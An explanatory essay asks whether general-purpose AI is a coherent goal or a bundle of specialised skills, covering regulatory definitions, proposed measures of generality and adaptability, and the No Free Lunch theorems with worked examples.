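# Is a general-purpose AI system a coherent goal, or only a collection of specialised capabilities?

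## What is called general-purpose AI, and what is in dispute

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence that can do many kinds of task. The best-known examples are chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can translate a letter or write a computer program on request. Developers design and train a specialist system for a single task or domain, such as finding tumours on medical scans. Several chatbot companies aim to go further and build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term that most often means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Some psychologists and computer scientists argue that no intelligence, human or machine, is general.

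### Models, training and systems

Nearly all current AI comes from machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. The resulting program, called a model, takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and computes an output, such as a label or the next word. The output depends on the input and on the model's parameters, which are numbers set during training. A large model has billions of them. The training software compares the model's output on a batch of examples with the output the developers want, calculates how the error would change if each parameter were slightly higher or lower, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times with further batches. Nobody decides what each parameter should represent, so even a model's developers often have to test it to find out what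 it can do.

A large language model learns mainly from text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research by an international group of experts, describes two main stages of training, called pre-training and post-training. During pre-training, the model learns to predict how each passage in an enormous body of writing continues. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips, or more. During post-training, developers refine the model using further examples of the behaviour they want and rewards for good outputs.

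Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark score is good evidence of how a model performs on similar tasks and weaker evidence of how it performs on others. Even for similar tasks, the evidence is sometimes weak because the questions may have been in the training data. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how well AI does in tests and how useful it is at work.

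People usually use AI models as part of a system, which combines one or more models with other software. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. Engineers often call the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions its harness. The distinction between model and system matters for any claim about generality. If a chatbot multiplies two long numbers by passing them to a calculator program, the system can multiply, but this doesn't show whether the model can.

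### A chess engine and a language model

A chess engine takes in the position of the pieces on a board and returns a move. It may play better than any human, but it cannot translate a sentence because it has no way to receive one. Everything in the program, from the input format to the measure of success, concerns chess.

A language model takes in text and returns text, and people can express a very large share of their problems as text, such as a contract to summarise, a faulty program, or a chess position in standard notation. The user states the task in an instruction called a prompt. The model's parameters do not change, so no one has to build or train a new model for each request.

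In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), the science journalist George Musser reports the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that the language model, like the engine, trains on one task. The model's task is to predict the next word, and on this view doing it well takes a good deal of knowledge about the world. To continue "the capital of Peru is", a model needs to know a fact of geography, and to continue a column of figures that ends in "total", it needs to add. A single training task can therefore give a model many abilities, at least when the task is rich enough. Experiments are needed to find out how many abilities a model gains and how far they extend beyond the training text.

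Musser also separates breadth from level of skill, which public discussion tends to merge. A pocket calculator does arithmetic far better than any person but does nothing else, while the first large language models could write about almost anything, though clumsily. Calling a system "general" is therefore a claim about its range, and beating experts at one task does not establish it.

### From the General Problem Solver to language models

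The wish for a general program is nearly as old as the field. In the mid-1950s Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, which first proved a theorem in August 1956, and soon afterwards they wrote a program that played chess. Each program did only one job. In 1957 they began work on the General Problem Solver, which *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) described. *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992), a history of Newell's research, recounts that he later called it the first program with "pretensions to generality". His reason was that it kept the method for solving problems separate from the description of any particular problem.

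The method was called means-ends analysis. The program compared the present state with the goal, picked out the most important difference, and chose an action that would reduce it. If the action was not yet possible, the program treated that obstacle as a new problem and applied the same method to it. Laird and Rosenbloom illustrate this with a traveller in Pittsburgh who wants to reach an office in California. The big difference is distance, so the traveller should fly. Flying requires having a ticket and being at the airport, so each of these becomes a new problem. The same procedure worked for logic and for number puzzles. Although the method was general, a programmer had to specify which features of the situation mattered and which actions existed before the program could work on a new kind of problem, and finding that out often takes most of the effort.

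For decades after that, the successes came mostly from narrower projects. The novelist Robin Sloan, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), says that landmarks such as AlexNet for recognising images, AlphaGo for the board game Go and AlphaFold for the shapes of proteins were each trained for a particular purpose. The term AGI grew out of impatience with this pattern. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024) that some researchers reacted to the attention given to systems like the chess computer Deep Blue by trying to return the field to its original goal. Around 2002, Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" to Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, who needed a title for a book on the subject. Goertzel recounts this in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* and adds that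 a researcher named Mark Gubrud turned out to have used the phrase earlier. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, told Scientific American that the label was in effect an insult to everyone outside the group using it, and that work on "narrow" goals such as games later helped advance the whole field.

According to the first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the best language model in 2019, GPT-2, could not reliably write a coherent paragraph and could not always count to ten. By the end of 2024 its successors could hold long conversations, write short programs, translate, and do well in university entrance examinations, all from prompts. They came much nearer to what Newell had wanted than the General Problem Solver had, because people could now describe their problems in ordinary words.

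### A working definition

Bengio and colleagues define general-purpose AI as models or systems that "can perform a variety of tasks", rather than specialise in a single function or domain. They contrast it with narrow AI, which is built for one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess. Laws that regulate AI use their own definitions.

According to the first edition, a model qualifies if it can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks, and it still qualifies after a company has tuned it for a narrower job. A system qualifies if it is based on such a model. Handling several kinds of data, such as sound and pictures, is not required. Both editions even count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules and cannot generate text, on the grounds that biologists can use such models in many distinct ways.

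That last case shows how loose the definition is. It doesn't specify how many tasks are required, how to tell whether two tasks are really different, or whether the tasks must be new to the system. A model prepared for two hundred tasks, one after another, could satisfy it. Most of the philosophical argument concerns a stricter sense of the term, which reserves "general-purpose" for a system that can also do tasks its makers did not list or prepare it for. The loose definition may be better for a survey of risks, since a model with many uses is hard to test whether or not its makers foresaw them.

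In the 2025 edition, Bengio also warned readers not to confuse general-purpose AI with AGI. AGI there meant a possible future AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks, whereas general-purpose AI included several systems already on the market. A person can therefore agree that general-purpose AI exists in the survey's sense and still think AGI is remote or meaningless.

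### Where the argument stood in late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). In a video demonstration, the model formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game. OpenAI said that the model could also lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return, and that it had helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. Seven months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had listed mathematics that needs new insight among the things general-purpose AI could not do. Such lists go out of date quickly, so they are a weak basis for an argument against generality.

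OpenAI did not officially call Astra AGI, as Android Authority noted in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said earlier in the year that AGI was "not a super useful term". Gizmodo (2026) observed that he said so around the time OpenAI needed to play down its competitors' advances. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, had already declared AGI achieved, according to the newsletter *Jensen Huang Declared AGI*. Google's AI leaders were signalling in August that it was within reach, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Because these people sell AI or the chips it runs on, there is reason to give their announcements little weight and look at the systems themselves.

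Researchers disagree just as widely. Agüera y Arcas holds that AGI arrived with the language models of a few years ago. Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI, told Musser that current machines do not qualify, because an intelligent machine would learn far more from far less reading. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a graded scale, and in the 2025 update of their paper they judge that AI has reached the "emerging" grade of AGI but not yet the "competent" one, as Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026). The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American in 2024 that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." The computer scientist Yann LeCun has said much the same, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has publicly contradicted him.

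### Three questions

Better measurements of Astra would not settle this dispute, because Gopnik, Bach and Bryson are addressing different questions. Gopnik's remark concerns whether "general" names a property that a system could have or lack, or has no coherent definition. Bach assumes the word is meaningful but doubts that anyone has yet built a general-purpose system, so his objection is about whether one can be built, and by what methods. Bryson's is about whether such a system, if possible, is a better aim than a set of specialised systems, each good at its own job.

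A person can answer yes to one of these questions and no to another. Suppose the head of a hospital's radiology department needs software that finds tumours on chest scans. She may find the idea of a general-purpose system clear and expect some company to build one before she retires. She may still want her hospital to spend its money on a program that only reads chest scans, because she can check it against thousands of scans whose diagnosis she knows, and because she knows every use her staff will make of it. She can consistently accept that a general-purpose system is coherent and feasible while rejecting generality as an aim, and proof that such a system works would not by itself change her mind.

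If "general" refers to nothing, there is no point in asking whether someone can build a general system, although it would still make sense to ask whether one program with fifty skills is a better buy than fifty programs. Even a coherent goal may be impossible to achieve. A perpetual-motion machine, for example, is easy to define, but no one will ever build one.

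## General-purpose and multi-purpose systems

A general-purpose system, in the strict sense, can handle tasks its makers did not prepare it for. A multi-purpose system also does many tasks, but its makers prepared it for each one, and its success on those tasks does not guarantee success on others. Suppose a company trains and tests a program on two hundred office tasks, from sorting invoices to translating letters into Dutch, and a customer then asks it for a wedding seating plan that keeps two uncles apart. A general-purpose system could handle this request too, but a multi-purpose system might not. Adding tasks to the list does not make a multi-purpose system general-purpose, because even a program prepared for ten thousand tasks may be useless for one more.

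*The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, makes the same distinction between a system that can do tasks it wasn't trained for and a product that bundles many fixed-purpose systems. A phone assistant that sets timers with one program and identifies songs with another is such a bundle.

The difference between multi-purpose and general-purpose systems matters for testing. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026), testers of a system with a set task know what to measure and what inputs to expect, and other testers can reproduce their results. Testers of a model trained only to predict text have none of these advantages, so they test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with questions that look little like the work people give the model. The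 makers of the two-hundred-task program can check each task, while the makers of a general-purpose system can only test a sample of tasks and hope it is representative.

Language models are hard to classify. In December 2024 an OpenAI employee, Vahid Kazemi, wrote that AGI had already arrived, because AI was now better than most humans at most tasks. The neurologist Steven Novella, in *Have We Achieved General AI* (2024), replied that a language model seemed to him "a multi-purpose ANI" (artificial narrow intelligence). Novella granted that language models do far more than a chess program, but argued that they reproduce patterns in human writing without understanding them. He also considered them brittle, meaning that users can easily push them past the point where they work.

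The relevant part of Novella's case is brittleness, because a system that fails whenever a request is unfamiliar can't be relied on for the next task. Understanding is a separate matter, since a system might do well on tasks nobody listed in advance without having it. Novella thought experts could clarify the terms either by reserving "AGI" for AI that derives new knowledge from a general understanding of the world, or by using it for what language models already are and finding a new name for human-level thinking. He was writing about o1, a 2024 OpenAI model, well before GPT-6 Astra helped improve the result on prime numbers.

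An ambiguity in the word "prepared" better supports his reading. Nobody at OpenAI trained a model specifically to make wedding seating plans, but the training text probably includes a lot of advice on them, so the model has had some unintended preparation. Language models constantly do tasks they weren't prepared for if only their makers' intentions count, but few popular requests are new to them if the contents of the training data count too. An odd combination, such as a seating plan that must also keep a particular barge level in the water, is therefore a better test of generality than a popular request.

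### The European Union's definition

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that put a "general-purpose AI model" on the market to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 3(63) defines such a model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other products. The article mentions self-supervised training, in which a model learns from data without human-provided labels, for example by predicting hidden words, but does not require it.

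The definition in the final Act does not require a model to perform tasks it was not trained for. A model trained on two hundred distinct tasks could meet the condition about a wide range, and the Act does not explain what "significant generality" would require beyond that. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) tabulates several rival definitions, including a stricter one from 2022 by Gutierrez and others, which requires that the tasks include some for which the system "was not intentionally and specifically trained".

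The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) later provided a rule of thumb. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly this much computation. Officials decided that a list of required tasks was not feasible because the models and their uses vary so much. The threshold in the consultation draft was ten times lower, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The guidelines do not bind the courts. Officials could impose fines from August 2026, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

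The European Commission acknowledges that computation is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and allows exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training used ten times the threshold amount of computation. Neither is a model that only generates music from written prompts and lyrics. The Commission's reason in both cases is that the model does a narrow set of tasks. It considers how many different things a model can do, regardless of whether anyone prepared the model for them.

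The legal definition therefore covers both multi-purpose and general-purpose models. This currently makes little practical difference, because most models above the threshold were trained on broad collections of text rather than on a list of tasks. It would matter if a company trained one very large model on several hundred specified tasks, because that model could fall under the Act even if it failed at everything else.

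Counting tasks is difficult because someone has to decide where one task ends and another begins. Translating from French and translating from Finnish might be one task or two. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) note that the meanings of "task" and "wide range" depend on each other. A regulator who divides work finely and requires hundreds of tasks may reach the same verdict as one who divides it coarsely and requires four. Burden and colleagues choose the coarse division and propose testing models in four domains: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning.

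### Four tests and one model

While the Act was still a draft, Uuk and colleagues looked for workable ways to recognise a general-purpose system. The draft wording was so broad that it might have covered linear regression, which fits a line to data. In a survey they cite, 45 percent of European start-ups thought their systems were general-purpose under that wording, and 13 percent were not sure. Uuk and colleagues propose four tests, based on quantity, performance, adaptability and emergence. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, is a good case for trying out all four, partly because the makers of the game AI Dungeon tried to confine it to one purpose, fantasy role-playing.

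Under the quantity approach, regulators draw up a list of tasks, set a threshold, and count how many of the tasks a model can do. One proposal suggested about ten tasks from an official EU list. GPT-3 can at least attempt most items on a list made for language models, such as the 213 tasks of the benchmark BIG-bench. It would look much narrower against the 19,500 tasks in O*NET, an American database of occupations, because many of those tasks require manual work. O*NET also lists recommending an economic policy and advising on one as separate tasks. Whether GPT-3 counts as general-purpose therefore depends heavily on the list, and a developer could escape regulation by keeping a model just under the threshold.

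A performance test counts only the tasks the model does well. Uuk and colleagues give the example of a crude autocomplete program, which could in theory finish a complex report but would do it badly. GPT-3 wrote fluent paragraphs but often got long multiplications wrong, so it would pass on some tasks and fail on others. Regulators would have to agree on a pass mark for each task.

Adaptability is how readily a model takes on something new. Players of AI Dungeon found that with the right prompts they could get the game to do other things, drawing on all of GPT-3's abilities. Nobody can do this with a face-recognition system, which produces nothing useful without a picture of a face. Uuk and colleagues count both instructions in a prompt and further training that changes the parameters as adaptation. But with enough further training, developers can fit almost any model to some new task, and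 that training itself prepares the model for the task. The players of AI Dungeon changed no parameters, so their success is better evidence that GPT-3 could do unlisted tasks.

Emergent abilities are absent from smaller versions of a model and appear when developers increase its size, data or computation. By late 2022 researchers had reported more than 100 in GPT-3 and other language models, including causal judgement and a modified form of arithmetic, so GPT-3 passes this test too. But testers usually learn of such abilities only after training, and Uuk and colleagues admit that a model may be general-purpose even if nobody has observed any.

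A multi-purpose system with a long enough list of tasks would pass the quantity and performance tests. The adaptability and emergence tests come closer to addressing whether a system can do tasks that aren't on its list. Uuk and colleagues recommend using the tests together, but they would let a system qualify by passing any one of them, so multi-purpose systems could qualify too.

### Subtracting the capabilities

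A sceptic might say that even adaptability is just another skill on a list. *Is Generality Just a Bag of Capabilities?*, an essay that grew out of a course on AGI strategy, starts from this doubt and proposes a subtraction test. The test is to list everything the laboratories want from AGI, such as mathematical reasoning, long projects and automated research, and then imagine that separate narrow models provide all of it. If nothing of value is missing, AGI is only a short name for the items on the list.

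A customer whose needs are all on the list lacks very little, though she may have to carry work from one model to another, as when one program translates a Portuguese contract and another checks the sums. But she gets no help with a task that is not on the list until someone has noticed it, gathered examples and trained another narrow model.

The essayist compares two imaginary systems. System A has 1,000 abilities but no transfer, so learning one task does not improve its performance on any other. System B has 100 abilities, but they extend to new domains slightly different from the ones it knows. In the essayist's view, B's value depends on whether it can build on each extension to reach the next. If each of B's abilities reaches one neighbouring task and stops there, B covers 200 tasks, a fifth of A's total. If every new task gives access to another, B gains 100 tasks at each step, matches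 A after nine steps and passes it on the tenth.

This comparison treats all tasks as equally useful. A hospital that needs only 50 of A's abilities should choose A, however long B's chains are. A person who doesn't know what she will need next year has a reason to prefer B, even if its chains are short, because A is certain to fail at any task outside its thousand abilities.

The essayist answers that people who want help with new tasks want adaptability, which is "a specific capability" and so can join the others on the list. But the new item would be something like "does tasks that are not on this list", and the test requires a narrow model that provides it. A model that did so could produce the wedding seating plan and whatever the next customer wanted, which would make it a general-purpose system. Unlike translation and chess, adaptability is not defined by a kind of task, so one cannot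 remove generality and keep adaptability. The essayist partly concedes this in a footnote, which allows that adaptability may be part of generality and not merely a result of it.

The answer is more convincing when adaptability is limited. A vision program that learns to recognise any new object from five photographs adapts only within vision. A list could include that skill, along with separate skills for learning new languages and new board games. A system with all of these would be general within several fields but unable to work outside them. Real systems may be like this, and only experiments can show how far their adaptability extends. The essayist also points out that bacteria, the most adaptable organisms known, are not the most general. But bacteria adapt largely as populations, through the survival of mutants over many generations, whereas a customer wants a single program to adapt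 within hours.

The essayist also complains that nobody seems to argue that generality is good in itself, echoing Glaucon's challenge to Socrates in Plato's *Republic* to show that justice is good in itself. That is probably true, but it does not show that generality is only a list of capabilities. Money is valuable only for what it buys, but a hundred pounds is still different from a hundred pounds' worth of groceries, and someone who does not know what she will need next week has good reason to prefer the cash.

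### Measuring how a system learns

If adaptability is what matters, a measure of it would be more useful than a longer list. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed one in 2019. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill by using enough training data or by writing their own knowledge into the program. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks.

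His formula gives a system more credit for a skill when the test situations differ more from those it has practised on. It then divides this credit by the sum of the system's starting knowledge and its experience, and averages the results over the range of tasks. If two programs start with the same knowledge and become equally good at an unfamiliar card game, one after 50 hands and the other after five million, the first scores far higher.

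Chollet also distinguished situations that are new only to the system from those that are new to its developers too. A chess program meets new positions in almost every game, but its developers knew it would be playing chess. A system shows that an ability is its own, and not its developers', only when it handles situations they did not foresee. This is very close to the condition that separates general-purpose from multi-purpose systems.

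The measure is hard to apply. Chollet expressed its terms using the length of the shortest program that solves a task, which no procedure can calculate in general. It is also hard to tell how much experience a language model has had with a given task when its training text includes a large part of the internet. Chollet therefore published ARC, a set of visual puzzles, as a practical substitute for the formula.

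### Measuring how evenly a system performs

José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a different measure in 2021, for what a system can already do. They separate capability, roughly how difficult a task the system can solve, from generality, which is how consistently it solves tasks up to that difficulty. An average score mixes the two. Suppose a test has 20 tasks, four at each of five levels of difficulty. A system that solves all 12 tasks in the lowest three levels and none above gets the same average score as one that solves 12 tasks scattered across the levels, although the first is more general.

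| | Steady system | Patchy system |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Level 2 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Level 3 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Level 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Average score | 60% | 60% |
| Capability | 3 | 3 |
| Spread | 0 | 2.45 |

A system's capability is the area under the line that plots its share of tasks solved against difficulty, with each level one unit wide. This area is 3 for both the steady system (1 + 1 + 1) and the patchy one (0.5 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.5), and both solve 60 percent of tasks on average.

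The spread depends on which tasks make up the total. It equals √(c(2d − c)), where c is the capability and d is the average difficulty of the solved tasks. Both systems have a capability of 3. The steady system's solved tasks range in difficulty from 0 to 3 and average 1.5, so its spread is zero. The patchy system's solved tasks average 2.5, so its spread is √(3 × 2), or about 2.45. Generality is one divided by the spread, so it is about 0.41 for the patchy system and infinite, the highest possible value, for the steady one.

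A user who knows how difficult a task is can predict whether the steady system will solve it. The patchy system is harder to rely on because difficulty is almost no guide to its results. It may solve one of the hardest tasks and then fail an easy one.

Still, the result depends entirely on which tasks the testers include. If they graded 20 chess problems by difficulty and a chess engine solved every problem up to level three, the engine would have infinite generality on this measure. The makers of the steady system might also have trained it on exactly those 12 tasks. The measure shows how evenly a system performs on a given set of tasks, so a multi-purpose system, or even a specialist, can score highly.

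Burden, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend a method that comes closer to predicting performance on new tasks. Its developers rated more than 16,000 benchmark questions for how much each one demands of various abilities. A model's level in an ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, excluding questions that demand even more of some other ability. A second program learns from these results to predict whether the model will succeed on new questions. Given one question that the model will get right and one that it will get wrong, the program typically identifies which it will get right at least 85 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. To that extent, past results can support predictions about new tasks, though these predictions concern the kinds of questions that benchmarks contain.

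### Eight senses of "general"

Chollet and Hernández-Orallo use closely related words for different properties, and they are not alone. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, found eight notions of generality in writing about machine learning:

- the variety of tasks a system performs
- whether developers could train it for any task, as opposed to its doing many predefined ones
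- whether the tasks or data in a test were absent from its training
- the variety of data it takes in and produces, such as text and images
- whether people find its performance surprising
- the variety of goals it serves
- whether it accepts problems stated in a general language
- whether it represents different kinds of problem internally in a general way

The last two items in the list go back to work in the 1960s by Allen Newell and others. They suit the General Problem Solver, although it handled only a narrow range of tasks. A phone assistant made of separate programs, by contrast, handles a wide range of tasks but may fail at all those absent from its training. Surprise is an odd item to include, since the same performance may surprise a newcomer but not an engineer.

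According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, most papers that rely on generality never define it. They call the result "generality debt", after technical debt, the software engineer's term for shortcuts that create more work later. Researchers and companies build it up when they use a tool's flexibility to put off decisions that someone will eventually have to make. A town council might buy a chatbot "for residents' questions" without deciding whether it may give advice on benefits, or how often it may be wrong. The council may first face those decisions when a resident complains. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions, and that a system advertised for every environment has none. They also raise an ethical objection, that a vague goal hides choices about which research deserves funding.

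This is a good argument against using the word carelessly, but a weaker one against the idea itself. The word is ambiguous, but each of its eight senses may be clear. Experimenters can check the condition about tasks absent from training, at least when they know what the training data contained. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not deny this. They want researchers to define specific, measurable properties before calling them desirable, and they admit that someone might produce an account of AGI that avoids their objections. They would still drop AGI as the field's guiding goal, because they prefer many specific goals to a single one and think the term encourages hype. A person could accept that judgement about what researchers should aim for and still think generality is a coherent idea.

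### Generality without intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) also object to vague terms, but the term they want to give up is "intelligence". They compared language models' scores on ARC with their rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. Models that scored higher on ARC were not reliably the ones people preferred, nor did they reliably do better on practical tests such as picking out names and other details from text.

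According to one analysis, talk of intelligence combines three assumptions: generality (AI should perform well across many tasks), stability (some fixed set of tasks can represent ability) and realism (a single real trait explains a system's success). On this view, evaluation needs only generality. People keep finding new uses for models, so no fixed set of tasks stays representative for long. Tasks also overlap in what they demand, so a model could do well on many of them without having a single trait called intelligence.

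They define a model's generality as its expected score on a task drawn at random from Q, a distribution that assigns a weight to each task in a range. The model's score on task t is f(t), which runs from 0 to 1. Researchers can estimate generality by testing the model on a sample of tasks, which is an advantage over arguing about intelligence.

But a multi-purpose system can score as highly on this definition as a general-purpose one. The paper's own thought experiment has this problem. Three engineers design robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One believes in stability and prepares a robot for handball and badminton only, and it fails at polo. Another believes in generality and optimises a robot for all three sports, which it can then play. Only the first robot faces a sport it wasn't prepared for, so no robot in the experiment succeeds at one.

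The definition also gives the steady and patchy systems the same generality, 0.6, if all 20 tasks have equal weight. Later in the paper, Dhar and colleagues argue that a mean score cannot distinguish a system that fails on trivial tasks from one that fails only on the hardest, and they turn to the 2021 measure of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. But they print a slightly different formula, which measures how far the solved tasks scatter around their own average difficulty, so a system gains generality by solving fewer tasks. In the example, a system that could do only the four easiest tasks would be rated about five times as general as the steady system, which can do those four and eight more. The original formula gives both systems a spread of zero.

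Dhar and colleagues answer the objection that a good specialist is often enough by arguing that narrow systems tend to be brittle and hard to maintain when tasks change. They also offer a mathematical argument for testing on many tasks. If testers draw n tasks independently from a distribution of tasks and ask m questions on each, the paper's final bound on the error of their estimate shrinks with the square root of nm, the total number of questions. An earlier line of the proof contains a separate term that shrinks only with the square root of n, and the final bound omits it without justification. That term matters because a million questions about ten tasks would show precisely how a model does on those ten, but ten tasks are still a small sample of those it might face. Even a sample of thousands of tasks supports a forecast only for tasks drawn from the same distribution, with the same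 weights.

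## Whether mathematics rules out a general learner

An average score over many tasks depends on how much weight each task has. In the mid-1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert proved the first of the No Free Lunch theorems, which cover the case where every possible problem has the same weight. In that case no learning method beats any other on average, and guessing at random does as well as the most sophisticated program. Critics of general AI often cite the theorems as proof that a general learner cannot exist.

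### What the theorems state

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider programs that search a finite set of options for one with a low value, such as the positions on a map for one with a low height. Each program checks one position at a time, never checks the same position twice, and chooses the next one using only what it has already found. Wolpert and Macready prove that, averaged over every possible way of assigning heights to positions, any two such programs are equally likely to find any given series of heights in the same number of checks. The programs therefore do equally well on average by any measure that depends only on the heights found. For example, a program that always walks uphill is as good on average at finding low ground as one that always walks downhill. The theorem doesn't cover running time, so one program may still finish sooner.

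The theorem about learning from examples, which Wolpert restates in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), has the same form. A learner sees the correct labels for some inputs, called the training set, and has to predict the labels of the others. If every possible labelling is equally probable, then for any training set d and any two learners A and B,

E(Φ | d, A) = E(Φ | d, B)

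Here Φ is the error on inputs outside the training set, and E is its expected value, given the training set and the learner. Φ excludes the training inputs because a learner can get their labels right by memorising them. The equation holds for common ways of scoring errors, such as counting wrong labels.

### Three settings on a hob

A small example shows why the theorem is true. Suppose a cook wants to know whether a pan of water will boil within ten minutes at settings 1, 2 and 3 of a hob. The label is 1 if it boils and 0 if it does not. Three settings with two possible labels each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions, the same number as in an example in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022). The cook tests settings 1 and 3, and a learner predicts the result at setting 2. It predicts the same result as the two tests if they agree, and 0 if they differ.

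| Labels at settings 1, 2, 3 | Labels the learner sees (1 and 3) | Prediction for 2 | Correct? | Non-decreasing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | yes | no |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | no | no |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | yes | yes |

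The learner is right about four of the eight functions, and no other rule can do better. The eight functions form four pairs, and the two functions in each pair differ only at setting 2. The two tests, at settings 1 and 3, can't tell them apart, so any prediction for setting 2 is right for one function in the pair and wrong for the other.

But the cook knows that turning up the heat never stops water from boiling. That leaves only the four non-decreasing functions, in which the label never falls from 1 to 0 as the setting rises. If those four are equally probable, the learner has a three in four chance of being right, while a learner that always makes the opposite prediction has a one in four chance. An assumption like the cook's, which leads a learner to prefer some explanations of its data over others, is called an inductive bias. The same bias makes the learner in the table wrong on three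 of the other four functions.

If the functions within each group of four are equally probable, and p is the probability that the true function is non-decreasing, the learner's accuracy is ¾p + ¼(1 − p), or ¼ + p/2. Treating all eight functions as equally probable makes p 0.5, so the accuracy is 50 percent. If p is 0.9, the accuracy is 70 percent. Wolpert's general formula likewise multiplies the learner's score on each function by that function's probability and adds up the results. He describes performance as depending on how well the learner is "aligned" with the problems it is given.

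The theorem is therefore compatible with a learner that does well across the structured problems the world contains, although it rules out one that is better than all others on every conceivable problem.

Wolpert describes the assumption that all problems are equally probable as a tool for proving other results, and does not believe it is true. In search, all programs have the same average performance over a set of landscapes only if the set is closed under permutation, which means that shuffling the heights in any of its landscapes always gives another landscape in the set. Real hills fail this condition because neighbouring points usually have similar heights, and shuffling destroys that similarity. Igel and Toussaint, who discuss the condition, report that such sets are a negligible fraction of all possible sets, and that practical problems are unlikely to form one.

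Wolpert also warns that showing the world is not uniform does not fully answer the theorem, because it does not show which learner to use. His example is cross-validation, in which a scientist tests several learners on data held back from training and chooses the one that does best. Averaged over all possible functions, a second scientist who chooses the worst learner does just as well. Nearly everyone prefers the first method, and Wolpert thinks they are relying on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down. A defender of general learners has to argue both that the problems people care about share some structure and that a particular learner's biases fit that structure.

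### Structure in real data

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) offer evidence for both in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them in a loop. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list itself will reproduce them. At most one in 524,288 strings of 0s and 1s has a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself, so giving every data set the same weight means giving nearly all the weight to noise.

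Labels in real data are usually more regular than they would be if all labellings were equally probable. If a trained network predicts labels better than chance, a programmer can store them in fewer bits by using the network's predictions and recording only the corrections. Goldblum and colleagues did this for several data tables and sets of small photographs, counting the network's size in the total. The labels usually shrank by far more than luck could explain if all labellings were equally probable.

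Goldblum and colleagues tested the biases of learners by training networks designed for photographs on tables of unrelated data, such as records of airline delays. They turned each row of a table into a small picture, with one pixel for each column. These networks look for patterns among neighbouring pixels, but the arrangement of pixels in these pictures has no meaning. The networks still predicted the labels well. Goldblum and colleagues attribute nearly all of this success to a preference for simple solutions, because a mathematical bound on error, based only on the simplicity of the trained networks, came close to the networks' actual error.

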